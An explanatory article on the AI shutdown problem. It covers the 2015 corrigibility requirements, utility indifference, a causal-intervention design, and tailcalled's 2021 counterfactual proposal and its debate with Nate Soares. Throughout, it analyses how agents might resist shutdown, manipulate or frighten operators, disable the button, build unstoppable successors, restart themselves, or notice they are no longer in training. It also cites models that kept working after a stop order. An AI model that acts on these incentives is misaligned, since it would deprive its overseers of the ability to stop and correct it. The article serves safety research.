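# tailcalled's causal counterfactual proposal for the stop-button problem

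## The stop-button problem and the attempts made before 2021

The stop-button problem, or shutdown problem, is the problem of designing an AI agent that stops when someone presses its stop button, does nothing to make a press more or less likely, and is otherwise good at its job. A simple machine is easy to stop with a button, but the problem is hard when an agent is capable enough to know that it has a button, foresee how a press would affect its plans, and influence the people who might press it. In November 2021 tailcalled, a pseudonymous member of the web forum LessWrong, proposed a solution in a post called *Stop button*. The solution relies on a kind of causal reasoning that other researchers had already applied to the problem, with mixed results.

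### Why an agent has reason to resist

Most of the theory concerns agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent that scores outcomes by how many cups of coffee it delivers has not been given a wish to survive. But it can't deliver coffee once it is switched off, so plans in which the button isn't pressed score higher than plans in which it is. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, because the agent can do more to achieve it while running than while switched off.

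Thornley's example of a system without this problem is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI. So far as anyone can tell, MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and has no means of stopping them, so its goals do not affect whether it shuts down. Goals do matter in an agent that can disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server or persuade its operators to leave it running. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven current models stopped every time they were told to, though refusals were mostly rare. Some carried on to finish a task even after confirming that the order was genuine.

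### The requirements of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their co-author Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Corrigibility" is their word for an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. They did not expect anyone to bolt their button onto a real machine. They chose it as the smallest case in which the general difficulty shows up, and they wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

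1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. Any machine or program that it builds, or hands work to, obeys the button too.
5. Apart from all this, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Penalties for specific bad behaviours, such as lying to the programmers or guarding the button, would not stop the agent from gaining by keeping the button unpressed. It would therefore look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the programmers' definition of "lying". Soares and colleagues compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Even if the search for loopholes fails, a machine that runs such a search is badly designed, so they wanted an agent that would have no reason to search.

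Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which includes whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. Any scheming happens in a₁, when the agent can deceive someone, block access to the button, or build a helper that has no button. The agent chooses a₁ by predicting what it will do at a₂ for each possible observation.

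The programmers supply two utility functions. U_N scores the normal goal, but the programmers do not trust it because it is only their first attempt at writing down what they want. U_S scores shutting down properly. Writing U_S is also hard. For example, if the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane immediately could endanger the people underneath. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function U that meets the requirements.

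The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent's behavior then depends on how many points a shutdown earns. Suppose normal running is worth 100 points, a shutdown is worth 10, and the programmers are as likely to press as not. An agent that leaves them alone has an expected score of 55. Now suppose lying to them would reduce the value of normal running to 95 points and the chance of a press to one in ten. Lying gives an expected score of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5, so the agent lies.

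Raising the reward for shutdown to 200 reverses the problem. Leaving the programmers alone now yields 150 points. Giving up 5 points to frighten them, so that they press nine times in ten, yields 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 200 = 189.5. Soares and colleagues proved that for any manipulation that sacrifices points to change the chance of a press, some shutdown reward makes it worthwhile: a low enough reward if the manipulation makes a press less likely, or a high enough one if it makes a press more likely. An agent with too high a shutdown reward is arguably worse to own than one with too low a reward, because if it cannot reach the button, it has a reason to do harm on purpose until someone presses it.

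### Utility indifference

In the example above, a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives. The agent then expects as much from a press as from no press, so it has no reason to change the odds. But the right reward depends on the agent's prospects. If they improve, say because it wins a lottery, 100 is too low and the agent wants the button left alone, and if they collapse, 100 is too high and it wants the button pressed.

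Utility indifference, an idea that *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) traces to a 2010 paper by Armstrong, is a way of keeping the two sides level. On shutting down, the agent receives whatever it would have expected to get by carrying on. In the 2015 model this takes the form of a correction term, f, which applies only after a press:

U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody presses

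f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the score the agent expects on its normal goal after taking action a₁, in the cases where nobody presses the button. The first term of f compensates the agent for what it loses by stopping, and the second subtracts what it would gain from the shutdown itself. If the agent expects 100 from running and 10 from stopping, f is 90, so it expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed.

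This partly works. Once the button is pressed, f is a fixed number that no second action can change, so the agent does whatever scores best on U_S, which is to shut down. It also won't give up even a small part of its goal just to change the odds of a press.

The failures have the same cause. The points from U_S cancel out on average, so when the agent chooses its first action it maximises only E[U_N | no press; a₁], and how well a shutdown would go has no influence on the choice. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the stop button would lower the agent's score on the normal goal by one point, and machines that ignore the button would lower U_S by a million points after a press, the agent still makes machines that ignore the button. This keeps the one point, and the correction term makes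 up for the million lost.

The same goes for the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out, for a simpler version of indifference, that the agent might find a slightly better use for the button's parts and take them. Soares and colleagues thought this family of failures the harder one to repair, because the refund is what makes the agent indifferent in the first place. They also saw a conflict between their own requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N until the press will not spend anything on brakes, because a maximiser of U_N wouldn't. (Armstrong's own version avoids the trouble with successors, they add, but still leaves the agent acting on false beliefs and taking bad gambles.)

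A second fault is that the words "no press" in that expectation make the agent choose as if it were certain that nobody will ever press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a later result of Armstrong's that indifference is in a certain sense equivalent to ignorance, where ignorance means a design in which the agent treats some event as sure not to happen. Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show a strange consequence of this.

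The agent gets 10 points if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays up only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't change the coin's odds, but because it switches the agent off after every tails, the agent's expected utility is calculated as if heads were certain. A more powerful agent of the same design could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. If the programmers were inclined to press the button on seeing something the agent counts as very good news, the agent would have a reason to change the programmers.

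### Intervening instead of observing

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin-toss fault, and left the details to later work. They had in mind the distinction between learning that something is true and making it true. A ringing smoke alarm is good evidence of fire. If you make it ring by holding down the test button, you learn nothing about fire, because the button has replaced the usual cause. Causal modellers write the second case as do(alarm = ringing). In general, do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, cutting X off from whatever normally determines it, and letting the consequences follow as usual. The probability of fire given do(alarm = ringing) is therefore the ordinary probability of fire, but the noise can still wake the neighbours.

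Replacing "given no press" with do(no press) in the coin example means that something from outside holds the button up, whatever the arm does. The coin is as likely to land tails as before. The agent expects 5 points with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build it.

Jessica Taylor, who also worked at MIRI, wrote out a full design along these lines and then showed where it breaks. In her set-up the button can go down only at one particular time, t. Beforehand a hidden three-sided die comes up "block" with a tiny probability ε, "press" with the same tiny probability, and "nothing" the rest of the time. On "block", an invisible mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. On "press", an invisible mechanism pulls it down even if nobody is near. On "nothing", the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but never sees the die. In the notation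 of the 2015 paper, its utility function is:

U = q · [die = block] · U_N + (1 − q) · [die = press] · U_S

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The number q, between 0 and 1, sets how much the normal goal counts against shutdown, and Taylor takes it to be one half. (With q very close to 1 the design becomes a variant of utility indifference.) When the die comes up "nothing", as it nearly always does, the agent scores zero whatever it does. So it plans entirely for the two rare cases, and in both of them something from outside has set the button. The die is a physical imitation of do(). Apart from the constant factor ε, the agent is maximising roughly

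q · E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S | do(press)]

This agent leaves the button alone. Pushing the button achieves nothing if the die lands on "block", guarding it achieves nothing if the die lands on "press", and the agent doesn't care if the die lands on "nothing". Until time t, the agent works towards an even mixture of the two goals, gathering resources and putting off big decisions because it will soon know which goal applies. After t, it pursues U_N or U_S depending on the state of the button. This improves on the 2015 formula because U_S now carries half the weight in the agent's early choices, so machinery that ignores the stop button has a downside for the agent.

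Taylor called her first problem "bad bets". The agent's choices depend only on cases where the button's position is unaffected by whether people push it. Suppose the operators are clearly about to push it, and a bystander offers the agent a bet: the agent wins a dollar if they push and the button stays up, and loses a thousand dollars if they push and it goes down. In the "block" case the agent wins a dollar, which helps with its normal goal. In the "press" case it loses a thousand dollars, but only shutting down matters there, and we can assume U_S ignores money. So the agent accepts. If the die then comes up "nothing", the button works and the agent loses the thousand dollars. Anyone who believes that pushing the button makes it go down can repeatedly win money from the agent this way.

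The other problem Taylor describes, "preventing resistance", is more serious, and she credits Yudkowsky with pointing it out. People who push a stop button and find it stuck will try something else, such as bombs, to use Taylor's example. The agent's normal goal counts only when the button is stuck, and bombs would then do that goal a lot of damage. The agent therefore prefers plans that keep people from using bombs, for instance through psychological manipulation. If it does this before time t, it does it in the ordinary world as well, because it cannot see the die. One could tell everybody not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor thought that brittle and unrealistic.

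She attributed both problems to the agent ignoring nearly everything that is likely to happen, which leaves it with odd beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend and do. She thought a form of indifference without the causal counterfactual would be better, but was quite unsure whether one existed.

### "Anti-natural"

By 2021 Yudkowsky had come to see the repeated failures as evidence about the problem itself. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from early September that MIRI (2021) published on 11 November, he said that, as far as he knew, every attempt to solve the shutdown problem had still failed. He also called corrigibility "anti-natural" in a certain sense. He said it is incredibly hard to find any coherent way of planning that leaves an agent willing to let someone shut it off "without incentivizing you to actively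 manipulate them to shut you off". This extends the dilemma of the shutdown reward to coherent planners in general.

Yudkowsky also expects that if an AI is trained to be corrigible while it is still too weak to do harm, its general planning ability will override that training as it grows more capable. He compares this to training a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts, then making it far more capable without retraining it. He expects the AI's general grasp of arithmetic to override those exceptions.

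It is hard to say how much of this to accept. The chat contains no proof, and a series of failed designs by a small number of people is weak evidence that no design can work. Thornley has since proved theorems that support part of the claim. Agents that satisfy some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. But the theorems don't apply to an agent that violates one of the conditions, and Thornley offers them as a guide to where a solution might lie.

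tailcalled quoted the "anti-natural" remark as the motivation for writing *Stop button*. The post does not reject it. Corrigibility might well be somewhat anti-natural, tailcalled allowed, but a counterfactual looked like a recipe for producing it all the same, provided that one applied it to the human attempt to press the button and let the button itself work as usual.

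## The proposal of November 2021

tailcalled's agent has one utility function, which stays the same whether or not anyone presses the button:

U = B_s + V_f

In *Stop button*, B stands for "the stop button gets pressed and the AI shuts down", within a minute or so. V is whatever goal the AI already had, which tailcalled assumes is unsafe. B_s is the value B would have if a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value of V if no human did. So the agent scores well if an attempt to stop it would succeed, and if its ordinary work would go well with nobody trying to stop it. tailcalled's follow-up of December 2021, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, describes the general idea as rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of for what happens.

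Both terms count whatever people are actually doing. When nobody tries to press the button, B is 0, but B_s can still be close to 1 because a press would have worked. If people are trying to press it, imagining that they are changes nothing, so B_s equals B.

### Computing the two cases

To work out B_s and V_f, the agent needs a world model, an internal simulation of the world and the people in it. The model's parts must be separate enough that the designers can pick out one variable, W, that means "human wants to press the button". They can then run the simulation twice for any plan the agent is considering. In the first run, they hold W at "yes" and check whether the button is pressed and the AI stops. In the second, they start from the same situation, hold W at "no", and measure how much of V the agent achieves.

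In both runs the simulation keeps resetting W, overriding whatever the rest of the model predicts people would want. Setting W only once, at the start, would not be enough, because the agent could then talk the simulated people out of their wish.

In the notation of the previous section, the two runs are do(W = yes) and do(W = no). Someone who wants to press the button still has to reach it, and may trip on the way or find the door locked. The agent's plan can therefore affect whether an attempt succeeds, but not whether anyone wants to make one.

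The first version of the formula left something open. People can want to stop an AI in many ways, and B may differ depending on whether they go for the button now or in an hour. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* admits this and gives a version that averages over the possibilities:

U = E_{s∼S}[B_s] + E_{f∼F}[V_f]

Here S is a distribution over ways of wanting to stop the AI, and F is a distribution over ways of not wanting to. The designers have to choose both.

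### Why the agent should leave the button alone

tailcalled makes three claims for this utility function: the agent won't stop people from pressing the button, won't press it without cause, and won't manipulate people into pressing or not pressing.

Suppose a programmer's hand is just above the button. An agent that cared only about V would grab the hand. tailcalled's agent calculates V_f by imagining that the programmer decides not to press the button and walks away, so grabbing the hand gains it nothing. When it calculates B_s, it imagines that the programmer tries to press the button, and grabbing the hand would prevent the shutdown it is supposed to allow.

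If the agent presses the button itself, V_f falls sharply, because the AI is now off in the case where nobody wanted that. B_s hardly improves, because in the case it covers, a human was about to press the button anyway. But if people would be unable to press the button even if they wanted to, the agent can raise B_s by helping them. The best way to keep both terms high is to make sure that people can press the button but don't have to.

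Manipulation and hiding bad intentions to avoid a shutdown have no effect on either term, because both runs fix the wish in advance.

This last claim covers only the wish to press the button. V may give the agent other reasons to deceive people, for example because people who trust an AI give it more freedom to act. tailcalled wondered whether adding a counterfactual in which everyone trusts the AI whatever it does would remove those reasons, but thought "trust" much harder to define than an attempt to press a button.

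People's opinions about whether the button should exist are also outside W. *Stop button* includes a table of imagined scenarios with a rating for each term. In one, a friendly AI does so well that people decide nobody should ever stop it, and they destroy the button. tailcalled rates B_s low and V_f high. In the next, the AI explains to people why they should be able to stop it, they keep the button, and both ratings are high. The agent therefore has a reason to influence what people think about the button. In tailcalled's scenario the explanation is honest, but an equally effective dishonest one would earn the same score.

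### A worked example

The post has no numbers, so the ones below are invented for illustration. B_s is the chance that an attempt to stop the AI would succeed, and V_f runs from 0 (the ordinary goal fails completely) to 1 (it succeeds completely).

| Plan | B_s | V_f | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button usable | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.88 |
| Disable the button | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Press it at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
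| Frighten people | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.86 |
| Watch people and press for them | 0.99 | 0.895 | 1.885 |
| Build a successor without a button | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.93 |

Leaving the button usable gives a B_s slightly below 1, since people sometimes trip. Disabling it raises V_f by only 0.01, because nobody tries to press the button in the case V_f covers, and the agent is protecting itself only against accidents, such as something falling on the button. Frightening people takes effort away from the ordinary goal and gains the agent nothing.

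So far the formula does what tailcalled claims. But the last two plans in the table score higher than leaving the button usable, and tailcalled acknowledged both problems.

### Watching people

An agent that tries to maximize B_s will guard against the chance that someone who wants to press the button dies on the way to it. It can reduce that risk by monitoring people closely for any sign that they want to press the button, then pressing it for them. In the example, this raises B_s by 0.01 and lowers V_f by 0.005.

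tailcalled expected the AI to build an elaborate system for this, unless someone solves the more general problem of agents that push every goal to its limit instead of settling for good enough. (Deep learning might help, tailcalled thought, because it tends to settle for good enough unless pushed very hard.) The post describes the watching as not a terrible problem, though it would be "neater" if the AI were less obsessed with the button. In the comments tailcalled allowed that the watching could become rather invasive. An agent that presses the button on people's behalf also has to decide what counts as wanting to, and someone who is merely annoyed with it might find that it has switched itself off.

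### Successors without a button

The second problem is more serious. *Stop button* describes the design as "not stable under delegation". If the agent has started a plan and people want to stop the agent, it will let them press the button and may help them do so. But it has no reason to connect the plan to the button, so the plan continues after the agent stops.

Neither term gives the agent a reason to build a successor that people can stop. B_s depends only on whether the original AI shuts down, not on what its machines do afterwards. V_f assumes that nobody tries to press the button, so a successor without a button has no drawback, and several machines will usually achieve more than a single machine. If accidents can also press the button, the agent has a further reason to hand work to machines that accidents can't stop. The proposal therefore fails the fourth of the 2015 requirements,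 that whatever the agent builds must also obey the button.

tailcalled illustrates how bad the result could be with a scenario in which an unfriendly AI starts turning the world into paperclips. People notice and press the button, and the AI stops, but its drones carry on until they have killed everyone and turned them into paperclips too. tailcalled rates both terms high in this scenario.

In the comments, tailcalled also pointed out a simpler trick. B requires the AI to shut down but not to stay off, so the AI could arrange to start up again, press the button straight away, and then pursue V without any further need to obey.

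tailcalled called the successor problem the main flaw in the proposal, and attributed it to the lack of an impact measure, meaning a way of scoring how much an agent changes the world. A footnote in the post suggests adding a third term:

U = B_s + V_f − I_p

I_p is the agent's impact in a third imagined case, in which the button gets pressed for whatever reason. Drones that carried on after a press would raise I_p and lower the score. tailcalled had not thought this through, and somebody still has to define I, which is the hard part. tailcalled considered that a separate problem. The proposal aimed to give an AI different preferences depending on what people want, without giving it a reason to change what they want. That is a fair limit, but an agent that meets only this aim could still cause the disaster the button is there to prevent.

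### How much V counts for

Multiplying a utility function by 200 normally doesn't change which plan is best, but it matters when the designers add V to something else. If V in the example runs from 0 to 200, leaving the button usable scores 0.98 + 180 = 180.98, and disabling it scores 0 + 182 = 182. The agent disables the button, because the small risk of an accident now outweighs the whole value of B.

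With these numbers, watching people stops benefiting the agent once V is multiplied by more than 2, and disabling the button benefits it only above 98, so between those factors it does neither. But whatever the factor, the agent does better by creating a successor without a button than by leaving the button usable. And if V has no upper limit, as with a goal of making as many paperclips as possible, the designers can't choose a fixed weight for B that is sure to be large enough.

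A commenter on *Stop button* raised a related worry about faked presses. Suppose V is large compared with B, and the agent sees what looks like somebody pressing the button. If the camera feed is fake and the agent shuts down, it needlessly loses a great deal of V. It therefore has a reason to disable anything that could shut it down before it has checked that the press is real. tailcalled agreed that designers would have to set the sizes of B and V according to how bad each kind of error would be.

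The same commenter asked whether the agent could think people were pressing the button by mistake. tailcalled replied that it could if they tripped and fell on the button, or if aliens forced them to press it. The agent could not think people were mistaken in wanting to press it, though a noisier version of the counterfactual would allow for that. In an extreme case from the table of scenarios, hostile aliens want to switch off the AI that is protecting humanity, so the AI guards the button against them while watching for any human who wants to press it. The aliens then alter people's brains so they want to press it, and the AI presses the button for them. tailcalled rates both terms high here as well.

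The commenter accepted all this for the sake of argument, but pointed out that it makes progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is easier to specify than other things that humans want. That seems plausible. tailcalled preferred to apply counterfactuals to simple, concrete behaviour because it is more predictable than something as abstract as human values, and reaching for a button is very concrete. However, the aliens example shows that whether a human wants to press the button can still differ from whether they press it.

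### Whose wish counts, and other consequences

The definition refers to "a human" and "no human". Taken literally, the AI may continue only if nobody on Earth wants to stop it, which tailcalled calls obviously unrealistic. The designers could count only one particular person, or only people nearby, but then they would have to decide what happens when nobody is nearby. tailcalled did not know which choice was best.

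Regardless of whose wishes count, the agent has a reason to keep those people alive, because a dead person can't show a wish to press the button. It will avoid killing them and try to stop others from doing so. This is useful, but the agent is protecting their ability to press a button, not their welfare. In the worst case, tailcalled notes, it might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

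The agent also has no motive to please anyone. A human employee who could be fired at any moment would try to stay on good terms with the boss. tailcalled's agent treats people's wish to switch it off as something it can't influence, so it never reasons that they will do so if it behaves badly. Removing the motive to manipulate people also removes this incentive to behave well, so if the designers want the AI to behave well while it is running, they have to write that into V.

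### Training

tailcalled did not claim to know how anyone would build such an agent, but offered a guess based on deep learning. The AI would learn a world model, and then learn a policy, its full plan for what to do given what it observes, by practising inside that model.

The world model would have two parts, one that predicts physical events and another that predicts what people do. The parts would interact only through people's bodies. The physics model would give the person model what someone can see and hear, and the person model would return that person's movements. To model a case where somebody wants to press the button, the designers would replace the person model with a model of someone who wants to press it, and leave the physics model unchanged.

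This replacement is difficult because the simulated people have to try to press the button in the ways that real people would, and in enough different ways. Otherwise the policy may learn to allow only attempts that resemble those in training, and people would have to act in some specific and unnatural way before the AI let them near the button.

Training then runs each scenario twice. In one simulation, somebody wants to press the button, and training adjusts the policy slightly to increase B. In the other, nobody wants to press it, and training adjusts the policy slightly to increase V. Since the two kinds of simulation are equally common, the policy that maximises B_s + V_f does best on average.

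If the wish to press the button were present from the start, the AI could tell at once which kind of simulation it was in, so *Stop button* suggests swapping the person model partway through. In the post, the simulation starts with the ordinary person model, but tailcalled corrected this in the comments, saying that it should start with people who don't want to press the button and switch to people who do. With the ordinary model, people's wishes would respond to what the AI did, so the AI would again have a reason to influence them.

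tailcalled describes the resulting agent as permanently fifty-fifty, before it looks at people, on whether it "should stop" or "should continue". It treats their behaviour as evidence about which is true, and assumes that nothing it does can affect the answer. This assumption is true in every training simulation and false in the real world, which is where Nate Soares concentrated his objections.

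An agent with a policy like this takes an attempted press to mean that B is now the goal that counts. The commenter who worried about faked presses asked why the agent wouldn't disable the button first, wait to see whether anyone tried to press it, and then pursue B in some crazy way. tailcalled answered that B includes shutting down, so the agent can't pursue B without shutting down.

### A confident agent and an unnecessary button

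Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought the counterfactual was a key part of what many people want from corrigibility. But he said that an agent that learns from what people do will destroy the button once it is confident that they don't want to shut it down.

In the worked example, disabling the button gains 0.01 if nobody is going to try to press it, and loses 0.98 if somebody is. If the two are equally likely, disabling it has a large expected loss. But if the agent has watched people closely for years and is more than about 99 per cent sure that nobody will try, it can expect to gain by disabling the button.

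tailcalled accepted that this would happen if the training simulations were very long, as long as the longest plan anyone could imagine. With shorter simulations the agent would plan less far ahead, which might also usefully limit its power, but it is then unclear how to get sensible behaviour from it over longer periods. tailcalled expected ordinary AI research to solve that problem along the way.

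Another option was to apply the utility function to each action separately instead of to the policy as a whole. The agent would then prepare for both cases at every step, however sure it was of what people wanted, and would never decide that it did not need the button. tailcalled suspected that this version would have problems of its own, and had some unfinished ideas for combining the two versions.

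Steiner also doubted that the physical button mattered much, since the policy, not the hardware, has to respond to people. tailcalled agreed that a proper version shouldn't need a button. With a good impact measure, designers could replace B_s with −I_s, so that the agent would try to minimize its effect on the world if people wanted it to stop. tailcalled would still keep a physical off-switch, as people do with other dangerous machines.

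## The debate with Nate Soares and the revisions that followed

*Stop button* was posted on 12 November 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021), the day after MIRI published the chat that prompted it. Nate Soares, first author of the 2015 paper, replied in the comments, and he and tailcalled argued over several days. For much of that time they talked past each other: Soares wanted to know what the finished agent would believe and want, while tailcalled tended to answer by describing how training would shape it.

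### Monday and Tuesday

Soares began with two scenarios. On Monday nobody wants to stop the AI, and it is pursuing V. Then it gets bad news, perhaps that the universe it can reach is much smaller than it had thought. It no longer expects more than 1 point from V, and a shutdown is worth 1 point, so it considers frightening people into pressing the button. It decides against this because only a wish set from outside counts, not one it has caused.

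On Tuesday, V leads the AI to build a machine for killing everyone. People notice and want to shut the AI down. It locks the doors that lead to the button because, by Monday's reasoning, their wish doesn't count either, since they have it for ordinary reasons and nothing has set it from outside.

Soares couldn't see how one rule would produce good behaviour on both Monday and Tuesday. If the agent treats people's alarm on Tuesday as a reason to stop, then on Monday it seems to have a reason to alarm them. And whenever it expects more than 1 point from V, it seems to have a reason to keep them calm.

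tailcalled replied that imagining a wish people already have changes nothing, so on Tuesday locking the doors brings B_s down to 0. On Monday the agent already has the points for being stoppable, and a real press would not add to them.

The earlier worked example supports this. Leaving the button usable scored 0.98 from B_s, plus the value of V_f. If bad news cuts V_f to 0.01, the total is 0.99, and frightening people can't raise it. A little of Soares's worry remains, because an agent that presses the button itself scores 1. An agent with almost nothing left to gain from V would therefore switch itself off, though it still wouldn't manipulate anybody.

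tailcalled also answered in terms of training, using an AI that builds an impenetrable lair around its button. Such an AI might learn to lock the lair only when people want to stop it for ordinary reasons. To do so, it would have to tell an ordinary wish from an imposed one, presumably by checking whether it had done anything to provoke people. But the training simulations run the AI's own policy, including everything it does to turn people against it, before they impose the wish to press. The AI would therefore meet plenty of imposed wishes that seemed to have a cause, and training would penalise it for locking the lair in those cases too.

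### Frightening people to find out

Soares did not want a solution that depended on claims about training, and he asked for the reasoning from the agent's point of view. In reply, tailcalled returned to the agent that doesn't know whether it should stop or continue. In the stop case, B counts, and people will sooner or later try to press the button. In the continue case, V counts, and nobody will ever try. The agent has no reason to frighten people and see what happens, because it believes its actions don't affect whether they try. If they reach for the button just after it has frightened them, it considers this a coincidence.

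Soares thought frightening people would be useful even to an agent with that belief. Tailcalled agreed that the agent has a strong reason to find out which case it is in, and Soares argued that it could do so by behaving so alarmingly that people would try to press the button unless something prevented them. He described a policy in which the agent wakes up, scares people, and then pursues B if they try to press the button and V if they don't. He expected this policy to score better in training than one that uses resources to keep both options open until late.

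This exchange led tailcalled to correct the training scheme in *Stop button* so that nobody wants to press the button at the start of a simulation. Scaring people then reveals nothing, because they stay away from the button in both cases. The time of any later switch must not depend on anything the AI does.

Soares restated the corrected scheme as two coin tosses. The first, at the start, determines whether people want a shutdown. The second comes at some unknown later time, and from then on it determines both what people want and whether B or V counts. Suppose the chance that the second toss is still to come halves every year. After three days that chance is about 99 per cent, so if people reach for the button, the agent's estimate of the chance that B counts rises only from 50 per cent to about 50.3. The agent resists because the second toss may still favour V, in which case it will need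 to be running. After twenty years, the chance that the second toss is still to come is about one in a million, and the agent treats people's wishes as good evidence of whether B or V counts.

Dropping the first coin, so that people react naturally until the second toss, would not help. Soares pointed out that the agent could then keep some test humans and check from time to time whether their wishes still depended on its behaviour. It would defend itself against shutdown as long as those wishes did.

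tailcalled's answer was to define the cases differently. The stop case would cover every sequence of events in which somebody tries to press the button at some point, and the continue case only the sequence in which nobody ever does. A single attempt, even on the first day, would then prove that B counts. tailcalled said an early draft of the post had used the words "ever tries", and put the confusion down to poor writing more than to a poor idea.

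The agent would still want to know soon whether it was in the stop case. People in that case might not want to press the button for years, and Soares thought the agent would try to hurry them. If their wishes still depended partly on ordinary psychology, it could pick somebody up and scare them so that any wish to press would appear as early as possible. tailcalled doubted that this would work well, since frightened people might hide their wish until they could act on it safely. tailcalled thought the agent would do better to make the button easy to reach, because people who want to press it and can will do so without encouragement. But tailcalled allowed that some tricks might work, such as acting harmless while pretending that the button was about to become inaccessible.

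Soares then supplied a stricter version and said he couldn't break it in thirty seconds, which he counted as progress. In this version, the agent is certain that chance alone determines how strongly people want to shut it down at every moment. If their desire to shut it down ever passes a fixed threshold, B applies; otherwise, V applies. The agent has a reason to watch people but none to scare them, because it believes scaring them can't make them want to shut it down any sooner.

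Soares's first wording used an endless series of coin tosses. tailcalled objected that people would then almost certainly want a shutdown at some point, so the agent would press the button at once. Soares's later wording requires only some random process that the agent can't influence. The designers could presumably choose one in which people's wish for a shutdown often stays below the threshold permanently.

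### Whether the agent would notice the difference

Even the stricter version needs an agent that believes its behaviour doesn't affect whether people want to stop it. That belief is true only in the training simulations, so Soares expected any guarantees from training to fail in the real world, where the agent's situation would be recognisably different from those it had trained on.

He imagined being the agent on its first day in the real world. The agent checks which wish the simulation has imposed on people today, finds none, and concludes that training is over. Its utility function depends on a setting that no longer seems to exist, so it may prepare for the interventions to resume and prevent people from shutting it down in the meantime. Or it may pursue whatever fragments of motivation training left behind.

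At first tailcalled asked how one should measure "out of distribution", since what people actually do might not be especially improbable among the training cases. A day later tailcalled withdrew this, reasoning that an outcome can be relatively probable and still be unlike the cases in which a strategy works. The example was a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Thirty heads in a row is more probable than any other single sequence of thirty tosses, but a method that estimates the coin's bias from the results, and works well on nearly all sequences, would put the chance of tails at zero after this one.

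Soares and tailcalled disagreed about whether a capable agent would notice when the strange force that acted on people's brains in training disappeared. Soares argued that an intelligent agent would work out that ordinary physics governed everything in training except this force, and so would notice when it was gone. He was suspicious of any safety scheme that fails if the AI realises something true, and thought that anyone proposing one should boldly state at the start the assumption that the AI won't realise it.

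tailcalled replied that neural networks learn whatever fits their training data. If people's opposition to the AI is independent of its behaviour in every single episode, the network can learn an exception for that one subject, and it has plenty of spare connections in which to store it. tailcalled knew of no proof that intelligent agents must look for a deeper explanation, and noted that most people live quite comfortably with odd exceptions. Training also improves a policy by small adjustments that raise its score, and no such adjustment would ever reward the AI for learning that it can influence people's wish to stop it.

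Soares thought this last argument proved too much. By the same reasoning, humans could never have invented condoms, because evolution never selected for inventing them. It selected for general problem-solving and the enjoyment of sex, and these later led people to invent condoms anyway. Similarly, training an AI to make paperclips rewards a general habit of working out what is going on, and that habit is probably simpler without an exception for shutdown. Another useful habit is to suspect that you control something if it was stable before you acted and changed sharply afterwards. An agent with this habit would soon suspect that it controlled people's wish to stop it, and would again have a reason to manipulate them.

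Neither tailcalled nor Soares had experimental evidence, but Soares's argument seems stronger for the agents that matter most here. Although a small network may well store the exception, an agent able to outwit its operators needs a good general model of people, and the exception contradicts that model wherever it applies. tailcalled partly accepted this view, admitting to having underestimated the argument, especially for an AI that keeps learning about individual people after training.

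tailcalled's remaining defence was specific to the stop button. If everything works, the AI shuts down soon after somebody first tries to stop it, so it has little time to discover that people react to what it does. This is reasonable as far as it goes. But the agent might also learn the truth from people who never go near the button, for instance if it notices that its explanations calm them down.

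Soares ended by restating the idea, which is that an AI sees no reason to deceive people about whether its purposes conflict with theirs if it assumes its actions have no effect on their wish to shut it down. He called this a worthwhile observation, but was uncomfortable that the AI has to believe something false, or at least act as if it did, and he quickly thought of a way to win bets from the AI. tailcalled answered that the falsehood was not arbitrary, since the training process selects it because it leads to high scores on B_s + V_f, and that designers can predict its effects from that formula and the real world. Soares concluded that the proposal had "the core of a good idea in it" but also much that it could do without, and it did not make him much more hopeful of a satisfying solution.

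### Why the method does not scale

On 6 December 2021, tailcalled published *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, which restates Soares's argument and limits the original claims. tailcalled did not think any of the objections defeated the approach for the stop button, but thought Soares's argument looked like "a pretty strong challenge" to using it for anything much beyond that.

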